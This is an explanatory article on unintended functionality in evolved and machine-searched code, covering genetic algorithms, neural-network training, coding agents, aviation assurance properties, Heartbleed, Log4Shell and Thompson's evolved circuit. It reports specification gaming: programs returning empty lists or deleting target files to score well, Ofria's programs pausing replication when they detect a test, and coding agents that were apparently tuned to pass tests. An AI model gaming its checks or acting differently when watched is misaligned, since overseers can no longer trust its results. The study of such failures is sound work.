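# Unintended functionality in evolved code, and why it is hard to verify

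## Writing a program and searching for one

Unintended functionality is anything a computer program does, or can do, that its specification does not call for. Programmers have always found some in software they wrote by hand. It is harder to deal with when a computer produced the program by generating many candidates, scoring them and keeping whichever scored well. Genetic algorithms work this way. Neural network training and AI agents that revise code until it passes its tests work similarly, with some important differences.

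A program is a set of instructions that turns inputs into outputs. For example, a program might take a year and output whether it is a leap year. A specification states what a program must do. For this program, the specification is that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. Engineers also write specifications as logical formulas or as collections of tests. A test pairs an input with the output that the specification requires, so four tests for this program could be that 2023 gives no, 2024 yes, 1900 no and 2000 yes. A fitness function scores a program's behaviour so that a computer can rank candidate programs. The simplest one here is the number of tests passed, from zero to four.

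The leap-year rule applies to every year, but the four tests check only four of them. A program that answers yes whenever the year is divisible by 4, except for 1900, passes all four tests but will be wrong about 2100. Engineers therefore often split their tests into two sets. The search uses the validation tests to evaluate programs, while the held-out tests stay hidden from it until someone wants to judge the result.

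### What the programmer knows

A programmer with this task goes from requirement to design to code. The rule has three clauses, so the design has three checks and the code has a line for each. If a colleague asks what the line containing 400 is for, the programmer can point to the clause it implements and explain the astronomical reason for that clause. The solar year is about eleven minutes shorter than 365¼ days, so the calendar drops three leap days every four centuries.

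The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought this ability to answer was the main product of programming and the program text was secondary. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he wrote that the programmer can explain how each part of the text corresponds to something in the world, justify why each part is what it is, and see how a new demand fits into what already exists. His best example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it using the full documentation and annotated text. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, although the compiler already had facilities for the job and the documentation discussed them at length. The first group spotted the problem at once. About ten years later, after other programmers had worked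 on the compiler without the first group's guidance, the original structure was still visible but no longer effective.

Naur bases this on experience, not measurement, and most people who have inherited a large program will recognise it. It limits what anyone should claim for written code, meaning code whose author chose each part for a purpose, because the explanation is in people's heads and can be lost. Evolved code, which a search keeps because it scores well, may never have had an explanation.

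### One generation of a genetic algorithm

John Holland invented genetic algorithms in the 1960s to study adaptation in nature and bring its mechanisms into computers. *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1996) describes the standard loop. The computer starts with a population of random strings of ones and zeros, each encoding a candidate solution, and calculates the fitness of every string. It then picks pairs of parents at random, favoring fitter strings. With some probability it swaps the ends of the two strings at a random point (crossover), and it occasionally flips a digit (mutation). When there are as many offspring as strings in the old population, they replace it and the loop repeats, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more.

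Mitchell's toy task is to find a string of eight ones. The fitness of a string is simply the number of ones in it, and the population has four members:

| String | Digits | Fitness | Expected places among the parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2.00 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1.00 |

The last column is each string's fitness divided by the average, which is 3. Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice proportional to its fitness. Four spins land on B and D for the first pair, then B and C for the second. By chance, A is not selected, although its fitness is higher than C's.

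B and D swap ends after the first digit, which gives 10110100 and 01101110. B and C happen not to cross, so each passes on a plain copy. Then mutation flips the sixth digit of the first child and the first digit of the copy of B. (At Mitchell's mutation rate of one in a thousand, two flips in 32 digits would be a rare event, but they show the step.) The new population is:

| Digits | Fitness | Origin |
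|---|---|---|
| 10110000 | 3 | B crossed with D, then one flip |
| 01101110 | 5 | B crossed with D |
| 00100000 | 1 | copy of C |
| 01101110 | 5 | copy of B, then one flip |

Average fitness has risen from 3 to 3.5, even though the best string, which had six ones, is gone. Mitchell adds that repeating the procedure will eventually produce a string of all ones.

Selection depended only on the last number in each row of the first table. Two of the new strings are identical, although crossover produced one and mutation produced the other, and the algorithm keeps no record of how each arose. It would treat 11111000 the same way, since that string also has five ones. Suppose that any string beginning 0110 also switched on a lamp in the next room. None of the original four strings begins that way, but two of the new four do. The score doesn't take the lamp into account, so switching it on wouldn't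 make the algorithm more likely to discard those strings, and the pattern could spread through the population because the strings containing it score well for other reasons.

The candidates can also be programs, in which case the method is called genetic programming. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, on the website of John Koza, one of the field's pioneers, describes a search for a formula equal to x² + x + 1 for values of x between −1 and 1. Fitness is the area between the candidate's curve and the target curve, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The four random starting programs are equivalent to x + 1, x² + 1, the constant 2 and x. The first is the best, with an error of 0.67. The second computes x² + 1 as x·x + 1, and crossover replaces one x in that product with the x + 1 from the first program. The result, (x + 1)·x + 1, multiplies out to the target, so the run stops after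 one generation. The example is contrived, as its text states, and real runs use thousands or millions of candidates.

In that run, the program equivalent to x + 1 is written as (x + 1) − 0. The mutation step replaces the constant 2 with x divided by x, which equals 1 for every x because the run's special division rule returns 1 when the divisor is zero. A programmer who wanted a 1 would write 1, but the fitness function measures only the program's curve. Unnecessary code accumulates in longer runs. Timmis, Amos and colleagues report in *Going Back to our Roots* that evolved programs tend to grow almost without limit unless the experimenter caps their length, and that most of the growth is code that adds nothing to the program's behaviour.

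Clutter of that kind is harmless in a formula. A worse problem is a fitness function that rewards the wrong thing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an experimenter who wants a robot to walk and scores it on how far it gets before it falls. That score would also reward a long forward lunge. The paper collects 32 anecdotes from researchers, many of whom found that they had specified something quite different from what they intended. The editors chose the stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that experts can make this mistake even when they write their own fitness functions.

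### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is a search for weights that give good outputs. The score is usually a measure of error called the loss, so lower is better. Take a network with a single weight w that multiplies its input, and one training example in which the input 2 should give 6. With w at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to w, here −16, so raising w will reduce the error. Raising w by 0.05 times the size of the slope takes it to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. Real training does this for millions or billions of weights at once and repeats it over many examples. The starting weights and the order of the examples involve chance, but the change to each weight is calculated, whereas a genetic algorithm makes a random change and then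 scores the result. The method also relies on the fact that a small enough change to a weight makes a small change in behaviour. Program text lacks this property, since altering one character can stop a program from running at all. As in a genetic algorithm, only the score guides the search. No step checks what a given weight is for, and the loss gives no reason to prefer one of two settings that score the same on the training examples. In the 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described this as a new way to make software, in which people choose the goal and a rough skeleton and optimisation fills in the rest. The essay lists among the drawbacks that the finished networks work well "but it's very hard to tell how".

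### An agent revising code against tests

*The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model in a loop that can read and write files, run commands and run tests, repeating until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) identifies two core components of such systems: generating several programs and selecting among them, and repeatedly revising a program using feedback from running it. Both are forms of search. *Satori-SWE* (2025) explicitly describes its method in evolutionary terms. In each round, a language model receives earlier attempts at a software fix and writes a new batch. This replaces random mutation, which tends to introduce errors such as undefined variables into code.

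Using a language model to generate variants makes them much better than random mutation does. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, planted up to five bugs in a tiny program that adds four binary digits and reports whether the sum is odd. Random mutation failed in 100,000 attempts to repair all five bugs in one step, while a small language model trained on human programmers' edits succeeded. Imitating programmers works better than random mutation here because several of the repairs have to be made together.

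That imitation also narrows the search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models alter a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. They used no fitness function, so any pattern had to come from the models. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Classical random mutation did not converge in a comparable way. The programs were short scripts for steering an agent around a grid, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary software, but the models clearly tended to return to familiar forms.

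The same tendency appears in a far larger program. In early 2026, sixteen copies of Anthropic's language model Claude worked in parallel to write a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C. Carlini, the researcher who ran the project, wrote in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that most of the effort went into the tests and the feedback around the agents, because the check on their work must be nearly perfect or Claude "will solve the wrong problem". In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), the compiler engineer Chris Lattner wrote that the result follows textbook practice, with a structure and terms familiar to anyone who works on existing compilers. Lattner also found design choices that suggested the agents had been working towards passing the tests, where a human would have built something more general.

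An agent's code is evolved in a somewhat different sense from Mitchell's strings. The model works from the written request as well as the test results, and it writes code with sensible names and comments, so a reader can often make a fair guess at what a part is for. But if the loop stops once the tests pass, it accepts any code that passes, including code with parts not mentioned in the request.

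### What else the program may do

A version of the leap-year program could answer correctly for every year and also save a copy of each question to a file. It would pass all four tests, and four thousand more of the same kind. A genetic algorithm scoring it on those tests would rank it level with a version that keeps no file, and an agent would have no failing test to prompt further changes. Extra functions can also be less clear-cut than this. One evolved electronic circuit, whose only task was to tell two tones apart, also responded to the length of single pulses. Programs written by people have unrequested functions too, and how much the two cases differ is debatable. But a person who wrote the file-saving line could explain, at least for a while, why it is there, whereas a search may leave only the program and its score.

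## What counts as unintended functionality, and whether written code has it too

The leap-year program that saves a copy of every question gives the right answer for every year, so it would be odd to call it incorrect, but few people would install it if they knew about the saved copies. Aviation engineers have separate words for whether a product does what it should and whether it does anything else. Their standards have long required that people specify a product properly, that it do everything in the specification, and that it do nothing it is not supposed to do. A working group that grew out of a US Federal Aviation Administration workshop in December 2015 condensed these requirements into three statements, the Overarching Properties. The NASA document *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains them clause by clause.

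### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The statements rest on a distinction between what people want and what they write down. The desired behaviour is everything that stakeholders, including regulators and safety engineers, need the product to do or not do. The defined intended behaviour is the record of those needs, usually a set of requirements, and so corresponds to the specification. The implementation is the hardware or software that someone wants approved.

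A product has Intent if the record captures the desired behaviour correctly and completely. It has Correctness if the implementation does what the record requires under all foreseeable operating conditions, normal and abnormal. It has Innocuity if nothing in the implementation beyond those requirements has an unacceptable impact, meaning one that undermines the safety assessment.

Suppose the leap-year program runs on an aircraft computer, where a full disk would stop other software from working. Each property can then fail while the other two hold:

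| Specification | Program | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 (someone forgot the century rule) | Follows the specification exactly | Intent |
| The full rule | Answers yes for 2100 | Correctness |
| The full rule | Right for every year, but saves each question until the disk is full | Innocuity |
| The full rule | Right for every year, and works out a number it never uses | Nothing |

The third program is correct but unfit to fly. The fourth also contains something that nobody asked for, but Innocuity permits it, so the property is weaker than a ban on unintended functionality. Holloway gives two reasons for not banning extras. Engineers often reuse an existing component when they need only part of it. They also make design decisions that create requirements no customer expressed, and Innocuity gives some extra assurance that these do no harm.

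The boundary between Correctness and Innocuity depends on what is in the specification. If it included "keep no record of the questions", the file-saving program would fail Correctness. Innocuity covers what nobody thought to forbid, and no specification could list all of that. Holloway also insists that the safety assessment cover the whole implementation, because someone who examined only the unrequired part could miss its effects on the rest. In the example, writing a short file is harmless in itself but causes trouble because the disk is shared.

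Holloway acknowledges that nobody has shown that a product with all three properties is always fit for approval. Since 2016 the group has challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but should still be refused. By 2019 none had done so, which Holloway calls suggestive but not proof.

The names of the properties can also mislead readers. Holloway compares them to variable names in a program and writes that Angie, Deanna and Trish would have done as well. The group avoided the word "requirements" in its statements because people tend to ignore the definition of a word they think they already know. "Innocuity" can still be misread to mean that the product is harmless overall, but a product can do harm by following a bad requirement, which is a failure of Intent.

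*From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) corrects five other misreadings. Three are that the properties are new ideas, that they are too abstract to use, and that they apply only to aircraft. The paper answers that they restate old principles, that engineers have tried them on real projects, and that only a few clauses mention anything specific to aviation. The fourth is that an applicant can satisfy them by working through a checklist. The properties are meant for technologies that have no agreed list of objectives yet, so the applicant has to propose the objectives and argue for them. The working group had tried to write criteria for judging products, but dropped the approach after case studies in 2018 showed its deficiencies.

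The last misreading is to treat the properties as synonyms for qualities such as robustness, which machine-learning engineers already measure. Daw and Holloway put the required level of robustness under Intent and the tests that check it under Correctness. They treat generalisation, meaning performance on inputs the system has not seen before, in the same way. But the possible inputs are often unlimited, so even when test scores are good, someone must also argue that the system stays safe on inputs beyond the tested range. The paper puts that argument under Innocuity.

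One of the paper's case studies established Innocuity without fully establishing Intent or Correctness. It assessed a neural network that monitored the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The assessors could not fully show Intent or Correctness because they could not establish that the data represented real conditions well enough, but they could argue that the monitor would do no unacceptable harm. That was presumably easier for a low-criticality battery monitor than for a flight control.

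### Five kinds, with examples from digital evolution

Innocuity is a way to sort unrequired parts by their impact, but anyone who has to find them also needs to know how they relate to the specification. The anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected show five kinds of unintended functionality when grouped by how the program relates to its specification. The editors grouped them mainly by what had surprised the experimenter.

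The simplest kind of unintended functionality is an extra capability. In 1990 Tom Ray built Tierra, a population of small programs that copied themselves. An instruction could jump to nearby code that matched a given pattern, even if that code belonged to a neighbouring program. Programs soon appeared that had no copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. They were shorter and so quicker to copy, and they spread. Ray had expected to tinker for years before seeing anything interesting, but he saw it the first time the system ran without crashing.

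Tierra is an imperfect example because Ray gave the programs no task, so there was no specification that parasitism could exceed. The collection has no entirely clear example of a program that does a specified job and can also do something unrelated. That may be because the editors chose stories that surprised people, which excludes extra capabilities that nobody noticed.

Another of the stories does show how such a capability can persist. Researchers using a system called Aevol let simulated organisms secrete a substance that helped their neighbours. They kept the fitness penalty for secreting low until secretion had evolved, then raised it. Most populations soon lost secretion, but a few kept it every time the researchers repeated the stage with the higher penalty. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion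 was likely to damage metabolism too. Selection cannot easily remove even a function that lowers fitness when it shares code with something the organism needs.

A program can also go wrong outside the tested cases. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects at random in each generation so that evolution could not build in the answer. Some networks scored very well despite having almost no internal connections and ignoring most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get everything right by eating every second item, without learning which items were food. They removed this advantage by shuffling the order.

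Some code has no effect, such as the junk that accumulates in long runs of genetic programming. Mutation and crossover usually do damage, but in a program that is mostly junk, the damage is more likely to fall where it doesn't matter, so the program's offspring more often work as well as it did. Junk code therefore helps a program's descendants survive the search, though it is of no use to the person who wanted the program. In early experiments, the programs eventually grew so large that testing them made the search extremely slow.

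A fourth possibility is that the program relies on an accident of its environment. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn which of its input signals to pass on. Some of the evolved solutions had too few rules to do this. The experimenters suspected a scoring error, so they ran one of these solutions on every possible input, and it was right every time. It worked partly because of the order in which the software running it happened to evaluate the rules. If a later version of that software used a different order, a program that had passed every possible test could start to fail.

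The last kind is an exploit of the scoring procedure. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them, using the number of tests passed as its fitness function. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and its peers. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use and got programs that stayed within the limit by sleeping forever, which uses no processor time.

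Some cases belong to more than one kind. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from getting any faster at copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. This exploit of the scoring depended on an extra capability, the ability to distinguish the test from the normal environment. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment.

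### Where the fault lies

A program is at fault if it departs from its specification. If it meets the specification and people still don't get what they wanted, the specification is at fault. The five kinds divide as follows:

| Kind | Example | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Extra capability | Running a neighbour's copying code | Nowhere, unless it does harm; then the program lacks Innocuity |
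| Wrong outside the tested cases | Eating every second item | In the program if the specification is a general rule; in the specification if it consists only of the tests |
| Code with no effect | Junk that researchers can delete | Nowhere, though it costs time and memory |
| Reliance on an accident of the environment | Rules that need a certain evaluation order | In the program if the specification lists the conditions in which it must work; otherwise in the specification |
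| Exploit of the scoring | Returning an empty list | In the specification, if the score is the specification |

Several of these verdicts depend on what counts as the specification. GenProg's users wanted a program that sorts, and a program that returns an empty list fails badly at that. But the search used only the fitness score. People who evolve programs therefore tend to have two specifications, one in their heads and one in the fitness function, and a program can satisfy one and fail the other.

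### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

All the examples so far come from searches. In two of the best-known security failures of recent decades, code that people had written, reviewed and released in the ordinary way could do something drastic that its developers didn't know about.

OpenSSL is a free library that a large share of websites use to encrypt their connections. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the one at the other end is still there. The first computer sends a message along with the message's length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL's code didn't check the stated length against the actual length. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to the message in the other computer's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

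Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, report that this code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and was released on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw in March 2014, and the OpenSSL project announced it on 7 April. The researchers estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. They found no sign in their traffic records of anyone exploiting the flaw before the announcement, but attempts began within a day of it. Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, traces the flaw to a German graduate student who worked on OpenSSL as an unpaid volunteer and a British consultant who approved the change.

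Heartbleed was a fault in the program, OpenSSL. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), the standard for the feature, requires the receiver to silently discard any message whose stated length is too large. The repair that Henson committed to OpenSSL adds that check, with a comment citing the section of the standard that requires it. Ordinary messages had always worked, so the fault was wrong behaviour outside the usual cases. It also gave attackers a powerful extra capability, but because it came from a missing check and not from extra code, a reviewer looking for lines with no purpose would not have found it.

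Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs of their own activity. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that in July 2013 a member of the open-source community requested a feature that would let Log4j look up data through a standard Java directory service, and supplied the code for it. The Log4j team reviewed the code and accepted it on 18 July. More than eight years later, on 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the feature's vulnerability, now known as Log4Shell. The team released a fixed version on 10 December.

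The lookup feature did what the request described, but Log4j also performed lookups on text inside the messages it logged, and much of that text comes from strangers. An attacker who got the right string into a log could make the program fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The national vulnerability database gave the flaw its highest severity score. The Cyber Safety Review Board called it "unintended functionality". The board concluded that a focused review by someone who knew the security risks of this directory service could have caught it in 2013, but that the volunteers had no such reviewer. Log4j's developers told the board that automated security testing would not have found it.

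Log4Shell was mainly a fault of the specification. Everyone involved would have agreed that text from a stranger must not make a server run the stranger's code, but nobody wrote that down as a constraint on the feature. In aviation terms, that incomplete record is a failure of Intent. The case is borderline, and could also reasonably be classed as a failure of Innocuity, because the request never required lookups from arbitrary servers.

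Both cases are evidence against the simple claim that people know what their own code does. The authors had purposes, the reviewers agreed with them, and very many people relied on the result, yet the extra behaviour went unreported for more than two years in one case and more than eight in the other. The cases don't show how often this happens in written code compared with evolved code, because they are famous for being so bad.

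### Does written software evolve too?

A more general objection to the contrast is that large programs are themselves products of evolution. In a 2017 book on the evolution of minds, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used software as a standard example of "top-down intelligent design", citing a lift controller in which an engineer has foreseen every contingency and imposed every behaviour. Lee replies in *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, a viewpoint in *Communications of the ACM*, that a lift controller is a simple program. Wikipedia, banking systems and smartphones came out of decades of revision and many failures. Programmers build new programs by combining and altering existing modules, and people copy and extend the programs they find useful while the rest disappear.

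Lee borrows a comparison from the French writer Alain, who observed that Breton fishermen copied every boat from another boat. Badly made boats sank and were not copied, so one could say the sea designed the boats. A boatbuilder in that tradition may not know why the hull has its shape. Many programmers are in the same position with the libraries they use. In 2021, many organisations had trouble finding out whether their systems contained Log4j.

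Lee's claim, though, is about which programs survive in a population. It leaves open whether a programmer had a reason for writing a particular line. Lee grants that people write software with a purpose, but adds that earlier software and the available tools shape that purpose. Similarly, a hull design may have become common because boats with other hulls sank, even if the first builder to try it had a good reason for choosing it.

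A commenter named Chung-chieh took the objection further under computer scientist John Regehr's 2010 blog post *Should Software Evolve?*, which argued against evolving code that people will have to maintain. Chung-chieh wrote that most large programs have evolved, including the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM, because their developers also tweak the logic more or less at random. Regehr replied that developers surely use trial and error in design and parameter tuning, but he doubted that they make many random changes to the core logic and asked for evidence. Chung-chieh answered that people are non-deterministic, so their changes are necessarily random.

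That is a much weaker claim. Nobody can predict exactly what change a compiler developer will make tomorrow, but the developer will normally make it to fix or improve something. A mutation in a genetic algorithm is random in a different way, since the computer picks the place and the new value without regard to the mutation's effect.

Regehr originally used the phrase about random tweaking to describe students. Some of them write a program, run the tests, change the logic more or less at random, and repeat until everything passes or time runs out. In Regehr's experience, this produces at best a fragile program full of needless special cases that gets untested inputs wrong. Although a person typed all of it, parts of it are there only because the tests passed, so it is evolved code in the sense used here. Conversely, an engineer can use a search to set one number in a design and know exactly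 what the number is for.

How much a maker can explain is therefore a matter of degree. Someone who writes a short program can usually account for all of it. The second group in Naur's compiler story had the full text and documentation but still missed the point of the design. Regehr's students could explain only some of their lines. An analyst who studies an evolved program for long enough may work out what most of it does.

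Written and evolved code differ more clearly in whether anyone ever gave a part a purpose. In 2022 investigators could trace Log4j's lookup feature to a request from 2013 and compare what the requester wanted with what the feature allowed. The people who fixed Heartbleed could cite the rule that the original code had broken. No such history exists for the connections in the evolved networks that ate every second item, because nobody chose those connections for a reason. The researchers could find out what the networks did, but they had no author's intention to compare it with.

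A part of an evolved program can have a function that explains why it survived the search but gives the user no reason to want it. Many evolved parts have a function in the sense in which biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood: they are there because they helped. The junk code in a bloated program has a function of this sort, because it protects the program's offspring from mutation. So did the code that made Ofria's programs stop copying during a test.

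## An evolved circuit that did more than it was asked

Unlike the anecdotes from digital evolution, an evolved electronic circuit provides a clear case of an extra capability. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that told two tones apart without visible error. Three years later, he and a colleague, Paul Layzell, published an analysis that explained most of how the circuit worked. They had found that it also responded correctly to single pulses, although no test had presented one.

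### The task and the chip

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* sets a task that would be trivial with ordinary parts. The circuit receives a square wave, a voltage that jumps between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second). Its output should stay at 5 volts for one frequency and at 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave against a clock, a component that ticks at a fixed rate, or against the charging of a capacitor. Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task couldn't be done. The available parts react within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond. In the *Discover* article *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, Taubes compares this to telling a year from a decade using only the second hand of a watch, without counting.

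The parts were cells on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by writing new settings into its memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's square grid of 4,096 cells. Each cell can take signals from its four neighbours, combine them with a simple logical operation such as AND, and send on either the result or a neighbour's signal unchanged. The settings for one cell take 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 ones and zeros describes a whole circuit. The number of possible strings has 542 digits, but Thompson ran only about 250,000 tests in his search.

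The manufacturer intended the cells for digital logic, which treats every signal as either high or low, although the transistors inside a cell can also produce voltages in between. Treating signals this way only works if designers follow rules such as letting feedback loops act only at the ticks of a clock. Thompson enforced none of these rules and tested every candidate on the real chip, so the search could use any physical behavior of the chip.

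### The search

The method was a genetic algorithm much like Mitchell's, except that the best string of each generation passed to the next unchanged. The population was 50, crossover happened 70% of the time, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in random order. During each burst an electronic integrator added up the circuit's output voltage. Thompson then combined the ten totals:

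fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × Σ iₜ (for t in S₁) − k₂ × Σ iₜ (for t in S₁₀) |

Here iₜ is the total for burst t, S₁ is the set of five 1 kHz bursts and S₁₀ is the set of five 10 kHz bursts. The score is the size of the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so a circuit could output the high voltage for either tone.

Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ to about 1/30,731 and 1/30,528 so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. When both constants were 1, such circuits scored just above zero because the integrator's readings for the two waves differed slightly, and the search got stuck on these circuits. An earlier scoring method had failed because it checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, so it gave no credit for small improvements.

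An oscilloscope showed how the best circuit's output changed over the run:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost steadily high for 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
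| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

By generation 1,400 the population had lost its neat response to the 1 kHz tone, and by generation 2,800 the high and low outputs had swapped. Thompson writes that some of the waveforms in between would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". These waveforms showed that the cells were not working as logic gates. Evolution continued for about another thousand generations with no visible change, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run took two to three weeks, at five seconds per test.

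### Finding the cells that matter

Thompson first traced the wiring backwards from the output and discarded everything with no path to it. About half of the cells and wires remained. But a cell can be connected to the output without contributing anything, so he then disabled cells to see what happened.

Thompson called this clamping. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again with a longer test than the search had used. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell, building up the largest set it could fix without harm. The procedure failed on some cells in one corner, because clamping any one of them lowered the score too little to detect, while clamping all of them did noticeable damage. Thompson dealt with those by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time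 in case a new clamp had caused an occasional spike.

Only 32 cells mattered, and some had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of these unconnected cells near the top left caused only stray pulses or a slight delay, but clamping one at the bottom right severely damaged performance, although no neighbour used the result of its logical operation. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Someone with only the circuit diagram would have deleted the unconnected cells as having no effect.

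These cells made the experiment famous, and later accounts have exaggerated the story. Davidson (1997), in the *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, counts 32 essential cells plus five with no logical connection to the output, and reports that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected the five. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives the total as 37 and says the circuit stopped working when Thompson disabled any one of the five. Thompson's paper gives the total as 32, and Taubes reports that the other 68 cells could be held constant, so the unconnected cells must be among the 32. Thompson's paper describes only one unconnected cell that severely damaged the circuit's performance when disabled.

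### Heat and other chips

During the run the chip's temperature stayed within five degrees of 31°C. At that temperature the finished circuit had a good margin for error. It gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, and it flickered between the two voltages for frequencies in between. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the boundary between high and low frequencies. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time, and when it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone similarly jumped to 5 volts.

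Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations in the new corner, performance was perfect again. Thompson and Layzell later reported that the circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same model, but they did not describe a complete failure.

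Taubes's claim that all Thompson's creations stopped working after a change of a few degrees or a move to another chip may be true of some of them, but it is too strong for the tone circuit. It fits a later experiment better. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved a circuit on a modern chip to produce pulses at a set rate, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third pulsed at a completely different frequency. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The output recovered when the chip cooled.

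In both experiments the circuit relied on incidental features of its environment because the scoring did not discourage it. Every test took place on one chip in an ordinary room, so a circuit that would have worked anywhere scored no better than one that worked only there. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures. Whitley and colleagues describe the apparatus Thompson later built for this kind of work and named the Evolvatron.

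### Why normal operation reveals so little

In 1997, Davidson quoted Thompson as saying he did not have "the faintest idea how it works". Many retellings stop there, including Damn Interesting's, which appeared eight years after Thompson and Layzell published a much fuller account.

Their analysis began from the problem that watching the circuit do its job doesn't show how it works. The search had kept circuits whose output matched the specification, so in normal use an observer sees only the specified behavior, a high output for one tone and a low output for the other. A conventional circuit with a clock would produce the same outputs. To learn about the mechanism, an analyst has to measure signals inside the circuit or test it under conditions it doesn't normally meet.

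A second difficulty is that an evolved circuit may not divide into parts with distinct functions. Engineers split a problem into pieces, build a component for each, and limit how the components affect one another. Nothing in Thompson's search encouraged such divisions. Many people take understanding a circuit to mean being able to name the job of each part, and Thompson and Layzell accepted that this might be impossible here. They proposed asking narrower questions that matter to an engineer, such as whether the circuit would keep behaving consistently for a long time.

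They listed eight tactics for answering them:

- measuring internal signals and creating abnormal conditions, for instance by changing the input or replacing parts
- mathematical analysis, of separate pieces if the whole is too difficult
- simulating the circuit on a computer
- rebuilding it from other components
- monitoring its power consumption
- picking up its electromagnetic emissions with a radio receiver
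- studying its ancestors in the evolutionary run
- comparing it with slightly different circuits in the final population

Several of these, such as disabling parts and recording internal signals, are also common in research on trained neural networks.

### The response to a single pulse

During evolution, the circuit had received only continuous tones, hundreds or thousands of cycles at a time. Thompson and Layzell had noticed that its output changed only when the input fell from high to low, so they tried sending a single pulse, with the input going high once and then low again.

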